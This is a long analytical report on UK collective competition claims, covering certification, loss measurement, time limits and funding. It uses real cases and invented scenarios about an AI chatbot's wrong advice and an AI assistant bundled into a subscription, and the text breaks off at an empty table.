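Suppose a passenger's flight from Manchester to Paris lands four hours late because of a routine technical fault. The airline owes £220. The passenger asks a free chatbot, which wrongly answers that airlines pay only when they are to blame and that this delay doesn't count, so the passenger doesn't claim the money.

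The Consumer Rights Act probably doesn't help, because the chatbot was free. The company had not advertised its answers as reliable, so there was no misleading sale, and the 1987 Act doesn't cover lost money. The passenger could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company took responsibility for the answer, that relying on it was reasonable despite the warning on the screen, and that they would otherwise have claimed. Asking the airline would be far simpler, and passengers in England can generally do so for up to six years, but this helps only those who discover the mistake.

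Suppose 100,000 people each lost £220 this way, £22 million in total. Most wouldn't know they had lost money, so few would sign up for a group litigation order. A representative could try to sue for everyone who asked the chatbot about a delayed flight, but some of those people got a correct answer, and others ignored the wrong one and claimed compensation anyway. Under the approach in *Prismall*, including them would defeat the claim for everybody. Narrowing the class to people who believed a wrong answer and lost money would require facts that the company's chat records don't contain.

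A court could perhaps declare that the company owed its users a duty of care when they asked about their legal rights. It would be harder to declare that the company had broken that duty to all of them, because the chatbot may have worded each answer differently. Each passenger would then have to find the old conversation and prove what they did next.

Passengers would be in a better position if the airline's own chatbot had shown them all the same wrong sentence. The airline would be responsible for the statement, its records would show who was on each late flight, and a court could decide once whether the sentence was false. The court would still have to decide which passengers had relied on it.

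## Would a tribunal let an AI claim go ahead?

Certification takes about 18 months on average from when the representative files the claim, according to Davis and colleagues. None of the certification tests is specific to AI, and without a real AI claim to examine, this section uses two invented cases.

In the first example, a company that dominates the market for home users' office software withdraws its £80-a-year plan, leaving only a £105 plan that includes an AI assistant. Two million subscribers pay the extra £25 a year for three years, or £150 million in all. Microsoft's customers could switch to a cheaper plan if they found it, but these subscribers can't, so their lawyers have a better argument that the company is tying the assistant to the software.

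The second is a variation on the delayed flights. The wrong answer about technical faults comes from an AI-written summary that a dominant search engine shows above its results. Again, 100,000 passengers lose £220 each, or £22 million in total. A wrong answer doesn't breach competition law, so the passengers' lawyers allege that the company abused its dominance by forcing an unreliable service on people who had few other places to search.

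### The representative

Under rule 78 of the Tribunal's rules, a representative must be able to act fairly and adequately for the class, have no conflicting interest and be able to pay the defendant's costs if the claim fails. If two people apply to bring the same claim, the Tribunal chooses the more suitable representative. Four applications had lost such contests by the end of 2025.

In January 2025 the Tribunal turned down Christine Riefa, a professor of consumer law who wanted to bring a £500 million claim against Apple and Amazon over an alleged secret deal that restricted sales of popular Apple products on Amazon. The Tribunal thought she depended too much on her solicitors and funder, and wrote that a representative cannot be "merely a figurehead". BCLP reports that it also doubted how well she understood the arrangements she had entered into. Legal Futures' *Class action representative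 "too reliant" on her lawyers* reports that this was the first outright refusal, with no chance to rework the application.

The allegations were not the reason the claim against Apple and Amazon was stopped, and Justin Le Patourel, who lost the BT case, has since refiled it.

Pay can also count against a representative. Anne Heal, the sole director of the company that brought the salmon claim, planned to charge £300 an hour, up to £316,950 in total. In its judgment on that claim, *Waterside Class Limited v Mowi ASA* (2026), the Competition Appeal Tribunal wrote that pay at this level suggested a motive beyond the interests of the class, and that it would normally expect pay closer to public-sector rates. But it refused to authorise her company mainly because she had put forward a budget of more than £20 million without working out how much of any award would reach the shoppers.

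Finding a suitable representative should not be hard for either AI claim, since Which? and several experienced individuals already do this work. But the representative would need to understand more than the funding. If the search company argued that it had fixed the summary in March, the representative would have to judge whether the class's experts had a good answer. An advisory panel can help. The panel in the salmon claim consisted of a former Which? lawyer and two former law firm partners, but a panel for an AI claim would need somebody who knows how companies build and test models.

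### The class

The subscribers are easy to define as everyone who paid for the £105 plan between two dates, and billing records would show whether a particular person did.

A claim can go ahead without such records. The salmon class was everyone who bought salmon from a grocery retailer for their own use between October 2015 and May 2019, about 35 to 44 million people. Few will have kept receipts, but the Tribunal raised no objection to the definition.

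The class of passengers is harder to define. It could cover everyone who searched for flight compensation between two dates, saw a summary and had a delay for which an airline owed them money. That would be better than "everyone who saw a wrong answer", because people could disagree about whether a summary that mentioned some exceptions was wrong. But it would include people who saw a correct summary or ignored a wrong one. The DeepMind patients' case failed in the High Court because some members had no realistic claim. Such members would probably be less of a problem in the Tribunal, which can award one sum for the whole class.

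A defendant can still ask the Tribunal to remove people who could not have lost anything. Which? has a claim against Apple on behalf of about 40 million iCloud users. According to RPC, Apple argued at a hearing in November 2025 that the Tribunal should strike out the claims of those who had used only the free version. The search company could try the same argument, since searching is free. The passengers would have a good reply, because each lost £220 that an airline would have paid them.

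### What the claims have in common

The claims must raise the same, similar or related issues. The leading case is Walter Merricks's claim against Mastercard, which reached the Supreme Court in 2020. The European Commission had found that Mastercard broke competition law in setting a fee on card payments. Merricks argued that shops had passed the fee on in higher prices, so shoppers had overpaid. He put the class at 46.2 million people and the damages at £14 billion, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. That works out at about £300 each.

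The Tribunal refused to certify his claim in 2017, partly because it thought the question of how much of the fee shops had passed on was not common to the whole class. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the Supreme Court thought this common question should have counted strongly in favour of certification. So a question can be common even when the answer varies a good deal between shoppers.

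The subscribers would have little trouble with this test, because their claims all depend on whether the company dominated the market, whether withdrawing the old plan was an abuse and what they would otherwise have paid.

The passengers' claims all raise the same questions about dominance and abuse, but the passengers did not all see the same wording. The summary for "flight delayed compensation" may have differed from the one for "does the airline owe me money for a technical fault". If the lawyers argued about individual answers, they would have 100,000 separate disputes.

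They could argue about the error rate instead. Suppose the summary was wrong in 30 per cent of searches about technical faults. That is a single fact about the product, and an expert could establish it from a sample. The Tribunal could then estimate how many people had seen a false statement, but it would not know which people had seen one or whether they had believed it.

Companies also change their models without announcing it. Summaries that were wrong 30 per cent of the time in January might be wrong 5 per cent of the time in June, and an average over the year would hide the difference. *The Competition Appeal Tribunal Rules 2015* (2015) allow for sub-classes, so the representative could split the passengers by the version of the model they had used. If one sub-class's claim is weak, the others can still go ahead. In a claim over the cryptocurrency BSV, the Tribunal struck out one sub-class's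 claim and certified the rest, although the alleged damages fell sharply.

To tell the versions apart, the representative would need the dates of the changes, which only the company may know. This is mostly not a problem for the subscribers, because they paid the same price whichever model they got. The company could still argue that by the third year the assistant had improved enough to be worth £25.

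### Why Merricks made certification easier

The Tribunal must also decide whether the claims are suitable for a group case. In *Merricks* it had decided that they were not, largely because it did not think the case suited a single award for the whole class. Besides the mistake about common issues, the Supreme Court found four errors:

- The Tribunal had given too much weight to whether the claims suited a single award, which is a factor and not a condition.
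- It should have compared the group claim with separate claims. If the difficulty of the evidence would not deny one shopper a trial, it should not deny the group a trial either.
- It had overlooked the principle that courts must do their best to put a figure on a loss even when the evidence is poor.
- It had expected the payout to reflect what each person had lost, which the law does not require.

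Lawyers call the comparison with separate claims the relative test. It is very easy to pass when losses are small, because almost any group claim is better than none. Competition Bulletin (2020) pointed out that an applicant also has no standard of merit to meet unless the defendant asks the Tribunal to dismiss the case. The dissenting judges warned that the majority's approach would "very significantly diminish the role and utility of the certification safeguard". Their concern was reasonable, since the government had promoted the scheme to business partly by pointing to that safeguard.

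Both AI claims would pass the relative test, because a passenger suing alone would face the same missing records and the same argument about whether the answer was wrong, with far less money to spend on experts.

The search company would still apply to strike out the passengers' claim. To defeat that application, their lawyers would need evidence of more than a wrong answer, for example that the company had kept an unreliable summary because it knew users would not go elsewhere. Without such evidence, the claim would probably end at this stage.

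The Tribunal also considers whether people could get their money back another way, including through voluntary refunds. If the software company offered refunds before the certification hearing, it could argue that the group claim was no longer worth its cost.

### Evidence that the loss can be measured

At certification, a representative must put forward a workable method for proving the loss later, but does not have to prove it yet. The test comes from a 2013 Canadian case against Microsoft. The method must offer "a realistic prospect of establishing loss on a class-wide basis" and fit the facts of the case, and there must be some evidence that the data it relies on exist.

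In the salmon case, two economists from the consultancy Oxera wrote 165 pages, excluding annexes. They proposed comparing salmon prices during the alleged cartel with prices before and after it. An economist for the subscribers could make a similar comparison using the software company's own prices, which the company certainly has.

The requirement for data is the main obstacle for the passengers. A company might keep a record of each search but not the text of each summary. It might have deleted both, or users might have cleared their own history. Typing the questions in again would not recover the missing summaries, because the model will have changed since.

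Tests from the time would help show what AI tools were telling people. In the Which? test of 2025, for example, all six tools got the question about flights wrong. But one test can't establish an error rate for a whole year, so a representative who suspected a problem would do better to start sampling answers at once and write to the company asking it to keep its records.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Tribunal generally can't treat another decision-maker's findings, including those in a regulator's report, as evidence of the facts. Follow-on claims are the exception, but a consumer-law finding that Microsoft's emails about Copilot were misleading would not prove anything in a tying claim. At certification, though, a regulator's report can help to show what evidence is likely to be available at trial.

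### Costs and benefits

*Merricks* made certification easy, but the Tribunal has since made it somewhat harder by looking more closely at costs. In the salmon case, for example, each shopper had allegedly lost between £1.97 and £10.71, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The cost of redress*. The claim's budget was £15.75 million plus VAT, with another £5.26 million for insurance against having to pay the producers' costs. If the claim had succeeded, there would have been further insurance premiums of up to £19.4 million, extra fees for the lawyers and a return for the funder of up to five times its outlay.

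The Tribunal then estimated what salmon buyers would get. In an earlier settlement over rail fares, under 1 per cent of the money had reached passengers. At a similar take-up rate, salmon buyers would have received between about £712,000 and £3.1 million. Even at five times that rate, they would have received at most £15.6 million, which was less than the budget.

The panel called the costs "inexplicably high", partly because Asda and Tesco were already suing salmon producers over essentially the same facts. The shoppers could have let the supermarkets prove the cartel and joined in only to argue about how much of the overcharge the supermarkets had passed on to them.

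Macfarlanes' *Not at all costs* describes the refusal as the first time that costs and benefits alone had made a claim ineligible. The panel still thought a group claim was appropriate in principle, since the producers might otherwise keep money they owed to shoppers, and suggested that retailers might help return close to 100 per cent of the damages. In May the Competition Appeal Tribunal gave the company until 3 July 2026 to apply again, with a hearing on the first available date after 2 November.

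Wolters Kluwer's *Waterside* calls the aim laudable but questions whether smaller group claims can survive this approach. The worry is reasonable because a case costs many millions to run whether the class has lost £30 million or £3 billion, so a strict comparison of costs and benefits favours large claims.

How easily the money can reach people matters as much as the total. In August 2026, the Tribunal certified the advertisers' claim against Google, which had a budget of about £30 million, more than in the salmon case. Google pointed to the rail fares settlement, but the Tribunal was not persuaded, because Google probably had contact details for a large share of the advertisers and could pay them "with no significant effort on their part at all".

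The subscribers look much more like Google's advertisers than like salmon buyers, because the software company bills them every year and could credit their accounts. Even if only a third of the £150 million reached them, they would receive £50 million, well above a budget of £20 million to £30 million.

The passengers' claim is worth £22 million. A budget as large as the one in the salmon claim would use up nearly all of that even if every passenger were paid, and the search company may not know who most of them are. To make financial sense, the claim would need to be ten times larger, and there would need to be some way of finding passengers through airline bookings.

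### Opt-in or opt-out

A claim that passes every other test can still fail as an opt-out claim. This happened to the £2.7bn claim that Phillip Evans, a former inquiry chair at the CMA, wanted to bring against six banking groups (Global Legal Post, *UK Supreme Court restores CAT judgment in £2.7bn FX cartel case*). The European Commission had already found that currency traders at the banks broke competition law by swapping sensitive information in chatrooms.

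A majority of the Tribunal refused to let the claim go ahead as opt-out, for two reasons. Evans had not plausibly explained how the chatroom exchanges caused the losses he claimed. And most of the claim's value lay with sophisticated financial institutions, which could have signed up but had shown no interest in doing so.

The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2023, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it in December 2025. According to the Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Evans v Barclays Bank Plc and others* (2025), a weak claim counts strongly against opt-out even if it is not weak enough to strike out. If people can practicably sign up, the claim should generally be opt-in. The Tribunal starts with no presumption in favour of either opt-in or opt-out. Lord Sales and Lord Leggatt, who had dissented in *Merricks*, wrote the judgment with Lady Rose.

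The court was concerned that the size of an opt-out claim can put heavy pressure on a defendant to settle even a weak case. Legal Futures' *Supreme Court overturns decision that class action should be opt-out* quotes the judges as warning of "over-enforcement, contrary to the public interest". Cafarelli and Holland, in *Supreme Court tightens the reins on opt-out collective proceedings in Evans*, rank the ruling with *Merricks* in importance.

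Evans's class also included individuals and small firms, who could not practicably have run their own opt-in claim. The Tribunal gave them little weight because their losses were a tiny fraction of the total, and the Supreme Court accepted this, so they probably ended up with nothing.

The same AI assistant may be sold to households at £25 a year and to a bank with 10,000 staff. If the representative put all these customers in one class, most of the claim's value might lie with large companies that could opt in to a claim themselves, and the households could lose their opt-out claim as a result. Leaving the large companies out would be safer.

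The software company might argue that it is practicable for households to sign up to a claim too, since it has an email address for every subscriber. The best counterargument is the football shirt case, which well under one per cent of buyers joined. The Tribunal can also consider how much each person stands to recover, and £75 over three years gives people little reason to fill in a form.

An opt-in claim isn't practicable, because most of the passengers don't know they lost anything and hardly any would join. That favours opt-out proceedings, but the weakness of the claim counts against them.

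### How often claims get through

Davis and colleagues counted 49 applications, of which the Tribunal had decided 34 by the end of 2025. It certified 26 in full and one in part, refused five, and rejected two because it preferred a rival. Davis and colleagues put the success rate at about 85 per cent (27 out of 32), excluding the two that lost to rivals.

The refusal rate rose sharply in 2025, when the Tribunal refused four of ten applications. Before then it had refused only one of 22, again not counting those that lost to rival applications.

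Ten decisions are too few to establish a trend, and the four refusals came from only three disputes. Two were the water claims, which a statute barred. The third was the songwriters' claim, which did not describe an arguable abuse. The fourth was Riefa's, the only one refused solely because of the choice of representative. However, the count of refusals leaves out the foreign-exchange claim, and the salmon decision came too late to be included.

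RPC's *CAT Collective Proceedings* (2026) describes a stricter approach by the Tribunal, with closer attention to funding, costs and plans for paying class members. But the Tribunal also certified the cloud software claim against Microsoft and the advertisers' claim against Google in 2026. A strong claim with good records still has a good chance, though an applicant can no longer expect certification by relying on *Merricks* and leaving difficult questions for trial.

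### The government's proposed test

Ministers want to go further. In the consultation they published on 17 July 2026, they wrote that "the threshold for certification is too low". Norton Rose Fulbright describes three proposed changes:

- **An absolute test.** The Tribunal would ask whether it is proportionate to use the opt-out procedure at all, taking account of the claim's chances, and not just whether a group claim is better than separate ones.
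- **More weight on costs and benefits.** A claim likely to bring its members a negligible return compared with its cost could not proceed.
- **Evidence for a single award.** The Tribunal would have to consider whether there is enough evidence to assess damages for the whole class.

Mayer Brown (2026) adds that the cost-benefit assessment would be statutory. Ministers also propose filing fees based on the sum claimed, according to Jones Day's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape* (2026). The consultation closed on 25 September 2026, and the relative test remains the law until Parliament changes it.

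On costs and benefits, the proposal would mostly write into law what the Tribunal did in the salmon case. It would change the treatment of the merits more, especially for consumers. Since the foreign-exchange ruling, defendants have tried to remove the opt-out status of existing claims by arguing that people could sign up instead. That argument is hard to make against a class of households, but BCLP points out that the new test would let defendants attack the merits of such claims directly.

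An absolute test would damage the passengers' claim more. Under *Merricks*, their lawyers can argue that missing records are no reason to refuse a trial, because a passenger suing alone would have the same problem and would still get one. An absolute test would remove that argument and require them to show that the claim was worth bringing and had enough evidence for a single award. On the figures here, they could show neither. The passengers would probably lose under the present rules too, but the new test would also stop a larger and stronger version of their claim, with a million users and a plausible abuse.

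The subscribers should satisfy the Tribunal on cost, and the price records would support a single award. Their risk is an early argument about the merits. To prove tying, they have to show that the bundled assistant weakened its rivals, and the best evidence of that may be in company documents they won't see until after certification. They would be fine if "sufficient prospects" meant only an arguable case, but if it meant something close to a likely win, the Tribunal could refuse a good claim because the subscribers' lawyers had not yet seen the evidence. Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence feared that a higher threshold would stall the regime entirely. That seems too pessimistic for a claim like the subscribers', but they would have to spend more of the same budget on certification.

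## How could loss be measured if users do not know of it?

After certification, the representative has to use a workable method to calculate what the class lost. This depends little on what the members know. Salmon buyers could not have told the Tribunal what a fillet would have cost without the alleged cartel, but an economist can estimate it from prices and sales records. An AI company's customers are in much the same position, provided that somebody holds records that show the loss.

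### One sum for the whole class

Section 47C of the Competition Act 1998 lets the Tribunal award one sum for the whole class. According to the official notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which introduced the section, the aim was to save the Tribunal from assessing large numbers of individual claims. A case can therefore succeed even when nobody could calculate individual losses, but the representative still needs enough evidence for the Tribunal to estimate the total.

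The award can only compensate the class, because section 47C(1) bars exemplary damages. Better Regulation's *Exemplary damages* reproduces the current wording, which dates from January 2025, when Parliament lifted the ban for people who sue individually but kept it for collective proceedings. A company that knowingly overcharged a class therefore owes it no more than one that did so by accident. If only one in three such overcharges led to a claim, a company could pay in full each time it was caught and still profit overall.

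### How the Tribunal measured Apple's overcharge

The Tribunal made its first damages award in a case about a charge that users never saw. Dr Rachael Kent sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million UK iPhone and iPad users. Apple typically kept 30 per cent of what users paid for apps, subscriptions and in-app purchases, according to Legal Futures' *Apple users set for damages after first trial win for collective action*. Developers paid this commission, and users saw only the final price.

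In October 2025 the Tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominance by shutting out rival app stores and payment services, tying its own payment service to the App Store, and charging developers an excessive and unfair commission. To measure the loss, the Tribunal needed the "but for" price, which is what people would have paid without the breach. Economists usually estimate this from the company's prices before or after the breach, its costs, or what similar companies charge.

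The Tribunal looked closely at the commissions that other app stores charge. Steam, which sells computer games, takes 20 per cent from developers with large enough sales, and the Epic Games Store takes 12 per cent. Apple objected to the use of Steam's lower rate, but in *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), an order refusing Apple permission to appeal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal treated that rate as evidence of competition. It left out Google's Android store because the CMA had concluded that Google had market power too. Apple also argued that its commission paid for the software tools it gives developers, but it provided no figure for them.

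According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's summary of the judgment, the panel settled on rates of 17.5 per cent for distributing apps and 10 per cent for handling payments inside them. Anything above those rates was an overcharge to developers.

Kent then had to show how much of the overcharge had reached users through higher prices. The Tribunal put the share at half. The evidence included economic theory, Apple's internal documents, a European Commission decision about Spotify, and natural experiments by the economists Professor Hitt and Dr Singer. In a natural experiment, an economist studies a change that someone else made, such as a cut in commission, to see whether prices also changed.

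For a £10 purchase at the headline rate, the sums work out roughly like this:

| | Buying an app | Buying something inside an app |
|---|---|---|
| Commission Apple charged | £3.00 | £3.00 |
| Commission without the abuse | £1.75 | £1.00 |
| Overcharge to the developer | £1.25 | £2.00 |
| Half passed on to the user | 62.5p | £1.00 |

The Tribunal described estimating damages as informed, skilled "guesstimation". It also relied on the "broad axe", a principle that lets judges estimate a loss roughly when they cannot do so precisely. In Hausfeld's *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store* (2025), Kent's lawyers put the total at about £1.5 billion, or about £42 for each member over nine years. If the Tribunal had estimated that developers passed on 40 per cent instead of half, the same calculation would give £1.2 billion, and at 60 per cent it would give £1.8 billion.

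Judges cannot deal with this uncertainty by deliberately choosing a low figure. In a 2026 judgment about a cartel in LCD screens, which Open Court Data reproduces, the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was wrong to err on the side of under-compensation when estimating the overcharge and how much of it the buyers had passed on.

Kent's class also gets simple interest at 8 per cent a year. A pound overcharged in October 2015 had earned about 73p by November 2024, so in a long case over small sums, interest can add almost three-quarters to the earliest losses.

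### Where Apple's appeal stands

The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2026), an order of 27 July, did not set the total and told the two sides to exchange calculations over six weeks. Apple does not have to pay until its appeals are over, though Kent can ask for the money sooner. Her lawyers had earlier calculated £1.2 billion, including interest, for the period up to February 2024, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*, but the award runs to 15 November 2024.

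Apple asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal after the Tribunal refused it in November 2025. Zekaria (2026) reported in March, in *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*, that the court would consider permission and, if granted, the appeal itself at a single hearing. News searches in late 2026 found no ruling.

Apple's position on one point has improved since the Tribunal turned it down. Apple had complained that the panel relied on a CMA study and the Commission's Spotify decision, and the panel replied that the law allowed this unless the Supreme Court changed it. A month later the Supreme Court restricted the use of such findings. The panel had used the CMA's conclusion to exclude Google as a comparison and the Spotify decision to help set the 50 per cent share, so Apple can now attack both uses. Its challenge to the 50 per cent share may not succeed,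 since the economists' experiments and Apple's own documents also supported that share.

### Invented example: a hidden cheaper plan

The figures in this example and the next are invented, and both assume that the Tribunal has already found a breach of competition law.

A dominant software company adds an AI assistant to its subscription and raises the price by £20 a year. It keeps the old plan at the old price but makes it very hard to find. Two million subscribers pay the extra £20, which comes to £40 million a year.

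As with Microsoft's Copilot plans, only subscribers who would have chosen the cheaper plan lost anything. If 40 per cent would have chosen it had they known about it, 800,000 people lost £20 each, a total of £16 million. The total would be £8 million if the share was 20 per cent and £24 million if it was 60 per cent.

Every figure in this calculation except the 40 per cent comes from the billing system, and the company's records could also help narrow that estimate. Suppose the company later wrote to every subscriber about the cheaper plan and 30 per cent switched. The share who would have picked it at the start is probably higher, because some of them won't bother to change now. Suppose also that half of new customers picked the cheaper plan when the company showed them both side by side. That share may be too high for existing subscribers, since new customers tend to be more attentive to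 price. An economist could reasonably conclude that 30 to 50 per cent of the class would have picked the cheaper plan, which puts the loss between £12 million and £20 million.

### Invented example: wrong answers from a chatbot

In a hypothetical case, three million people use a free chatbot. Over a year, it gives 2 per cent of them (60,000 people) a materially wrong answer, meaning one that could cost them money. One in ten of those people (6,000) act on the answer and lose £50 each. The total loss is £300,000, or 10p per user.

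Nobody knows the 2 per cent or the 10 per cent with any confidence. Published tests of chatbots, such as those by Which?, score answers to chosen questions and do not measure how often ordinary users get a harmful one. If both rates were three times higher, 54,000 people would have lost £2.7 million, nine times as much, and if both were a third as high, the total would be about £33,000.

| | Hidden cheaper plan | Wrong answers |
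|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 million | 3 million |
| Share who lost money | 40 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Loss for each of them | £20 | £50 |
| Total loss | £16 million | £300,000 |
| Average for each user | £8 | 10p |
| Range if the rates are wrong | £8 million to £24 million | £33,000 to £2.7 million |

The £50 average is also uncertain. If 60 of the 6,000 people had each lost £5,000, perhaps by failing to declare an illness to a travel insurer, their losses would double the total. An economist who surveyed a few hundred victims could easily miss all 60 or happen to include several, and the two estimates would be very different.

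A single award therefore suits a uniform overcharge much better than scattered mistakes. The subscription company did the same thing to everybody and recorded the price, so the economist has only one real unknown to estimate. For the chatbot, the economist has to multiply several uncertain estimates together, which compounds their errors.

### What evidence could narrow the chatbot estimate?

Experts could estimate the error rate fairly cheaply from conversation logs. They could read the conversations of 2,000 users picked at random and count how many users received a materially wrong answer. If they found 40, or 2 per cent, the true rate would very probably lie between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. They could do this for each version of the chatbot, using the company's version records.

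If the company had deleted its logs, the representative could use disclosure, the process by which each side must hand over relevant documents, to seek the results of the company's pre-release tests. These may include error rates on financial or legal questions. User complaints would help to show which mistakes cost money. An outside audit could fill some gaps if the auditor had saved the chatbot's answers at the time, but the auditor's questions might be harder or easier than the ones users asked.

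The company's records can't show who acted on the answers, but a survey of people who had received a wrong one could help estimate how many did. Since people can't report a loss they don't know about, the survey would have to ask what they did next, such as whether they claimed compensation from the airline. If 50 out of 500 had acted on the answer, the true rate would probably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent.

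Combining the ends of those two ranges gives a total of roughly £155,000 to £490,000. The top figure is about three times the bottom one, the same ratio as for the hidden plan before any research. Good evidence could therefore resolve most of the uncertainty, at least if the £50 average proved accurate, but it would not make the claim bigger. Even at £490,000 for every three million users, the class would need more than 180 million members for its losses to reach £30 million, the budget in the advertisers' claim against Google.

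Economists could sometimes estimate the total loss without finding any victims. Suppose one version of the chatbot gave a wrong answer about delayed flights from March to June and the next version corrected it. If fewer delayed passengers claimed compensation between March and June than before or after, the gap would suggest how much passengers had lost. A similar natural experiment helped in the Apple case. The method would work only if the chatbot had misled enough passengers to visibly change the airlines' figures, and if nothing else had changed in those months.

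Another approach is to estimate how much less the product was worth, regardless of what users did with the answers. Suppose 300,000 of the three million users paid £10 a month for a better version, and its mistakes made it worth 5 per cent less. Each would have lost £6 a year, for a total of £1.8 million, six times the original estimate. This treats scattered mistakes as a uniform overcharge, which suits section 47C. But the free users would get nothing, and the company could reply that its price already allowed for mistakes, since it had warned users to expect them.

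### How long do people have to claim?

Someone who doesn't know about a loss can run out of time to sue over it. A customer normally has six years from a breach of contract to sue, even if they discover the breach later than that, unless the company deliberately concealed it. People who lose money through bad advice may have longer under negligence law, because they can sue within three years of when they could reasonably have found out, up to 15 years after the careless act.

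The time limits in competition law are more generous still. For breaches and losses since 9 March 2017, Schedule 8A to the Competition Act 1998 gives people six years to bring a claim in England and five in Scotland. The period starts only once the breach has ended and the claimant knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the breach, the loss and who was responsible. If a company overcharged subscribers in England from 2026 to 2028 and they could first have learned of it in 2030, they would have until 2036 to claim.

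This rule suits hidden losses, but "could reasonably be expected to know" is open to dispute. A company might argue that a widely reported investigation should have alerted everybody, even though some members had never heard of it. Representatives can avoid the problem by claiming only for recent purchases, but this excludes older losses. Davis and colleagues report that one of the 2025 claims against Amazon, over rules that allegedly stopped sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere, covers purchases in the six years before 14 August 2025, or five where Scots law applies.

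A claim can also leave out later losses. The Tribunal refused Kent's request to include her class's losses between November 2024 and the judgment in October 2025, so users who overpaid in those eleven months would need a new claim.

For AI products, the evidence may be lost before the time limit for suing expires. Subscribers who discover an overcharge after five years will probably find that the company still has its accounts. But a chatbot company may have kept neither the conversations nor the old model, and a legal right to sue in 2036 is of little use if nobody can show what the chatbot told people in 2026.

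### Is it fair to pay people who lost nothing?

If the software company paid £16 million and every subscriber got an equal share, each would receive £8. The 800,000 people who had each lost £20 would be £12 short. The other 1.2 million, who wanted the assistant and got what they paid for, would receive £9.6 million between them.

This looks wrong if damages are meant to put people back where they would have been. The usual defence is that the company has paid the right total, and that without an award it would keep all £16 million. The Supreme Court accepted in *Merricks* that payouts need not match individual losses. There is also no practical way to sort the subscribers perfectly, since many couldn't say with confidence which plan they would have picked two years ago.

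The company's records would allow a better guess, though. If a million subscribers had never opened the assistant, the Tribunal could share the money among them alone, at £16 each. This would pay a few people who had wanted the assistant but never tried it, and exclude a few who had tried it once out of curiosity, but that seems fair enough for sums this small.

Kent's award has the same weakness on a larger scale. The 50 per cent is an average across developers, some of whom would probably have charged the same price whatever commission Apple took. A user who bought only from those developers is in the class despite having lost nothing.

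Equal shares make no sense in the chatbot case. Each user would get 10p, even a user who had lost £50, and 99.8 per cent of the money would go to people the chatbot had not harmed. The Tribunal could reserve the money for users who came forward with proof, but most of the 6,000 harmed users do not know that they have a claim.

### Losses without a price: Gormsen v Meta

Facebook users paid nothing, so economists have no price to compare. Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is trying to overcome that problem in an opt-out claim against Meta for more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026) values the claim at about £3 billion, or roughly £65 per person.

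Gormsen alleges that Meta made people hand over data about what they did on Instagram and on other companies' websites and apps as a condition of using Facebook. Her main argument is that without this abuse Meta would have had to pay for the data. Meta replies that it would never have paid, and that no online platform of its kind pays its users. If the Tribunal accepts that, the "but for" price is zero and the users have lost nothing.

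Gormsen therefore added a second argument, for "user damages", a reasonable fee for using something without permission, even if the owner lost no money. In the classic example, a man who takes another's horse for a ride must pay even if he returns it in good health. English courts have long awarded such fees for the use of land and patents, and in 2018 the Supreme Court confirmed that they compensate the owner. That matters because section 47C does not allow payments meant as punishment.

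Gormsen's economist would set the fee using a Nash bargaining model, a standard way to predict how two sides would split the gains from a deal. In an invented example, a user's data earns the company £10 a year, and the user would not part with it for less than £2. A deal therefore creates £8 of value. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the user gets the £2 minimum plus half of the £8, or £6. If the company has three-quarters of the bargaining power, the user gets £4.

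The size of the loss depends heavily on whether users are assumed to bargain alone or together. Meta loses almost nothing if one person withholds their data, so it has little reason to pay that person, but it would lose a great deal if all 46 million users withheld theirs. According to *Something for nothing* (Ojukwu and Tweddell, 2026), an article from a law firm that often acts for claimants, Meta argued in the Tribunal that an imaginary collective bargain would overstate what individual users would have agreed, and that user damages were too individual for a single award. The Tribunal replied that demanding individual proof of loss would go against section 47C(2), and in September 2025 it let Gormsen add the collective bargain argument.

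Meta appealed, arguing that user damages are never available for a breach of competition law. It relied mainly on an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal had refused to let the victims of a vitamin cartel claim the cartel's profits. The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal on 29 July in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026). Lord Justice Green noted that nobody had asked for user damages in the vitamins case, and he thought it "strongly arguable" that the case did not rule them out. Meta also argued that users had agreed to hand over their data, but he thought it at least arguable that such agreement does not count if a dominant company obtained it unfairly.

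The ruling leaves the question of whether Facebook users are owed anything to the trial, which is due to start in October 2028. Green also suggested that Gormsen might not need user damages. To decide whether Meta's terms were unfair, the Tribunal would probably have to work out what fair terms were, and the loss would be the difference between those and Meta's terms. Internal documents showing what Meta thought the data was worth could be compelling evidence.

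In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them, and many users refused. Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that the change cost it about $10 billion. That figure isn't limited to British users, and it reflects what Meta earns from the data, not what Meta would have paid for it, but it shows that the data has a measurable value.

A similar claim could suit people whose posts or conversations a dominant company used to train AI without giving them a real choice. An economist could start from some market prices, since Google and OpenAI have paid Reddit for access to its users' posts. But one person's posts add so little to a model that each person's fee might be pennies. User damages would not help people who followed a chatbot's bad advice, because the company took nothing from them that it could have paid for.

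## Who pays for a claim, and how long does it take?

Members of an opt-out class pay nothing towards the case, and many never hear of it, so the representative has to raise the money for lawyers and economists elsewhere. The representative also risks a large bill, because the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, as in the BT case.

A litigation funder pays the class's lawyers and experts during the case, and loses that money if the claim fails. An insurer sells an "after the event" policy, which pays the defendant's costs if the class loses. The cover can be too small. In October 2026, carmakers that had largely defeated a mass claim over diesel emissions asked the High Court for more than £120 million towards their costs. The claimants warned that their insurance might not cover the bill, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*.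 That claim was outside the Tribunal, but a representative who loses in the Tribunal faces the same kind of demand.

Figures from the Tribunal's judgments show what the class's side spends:

| Claim | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
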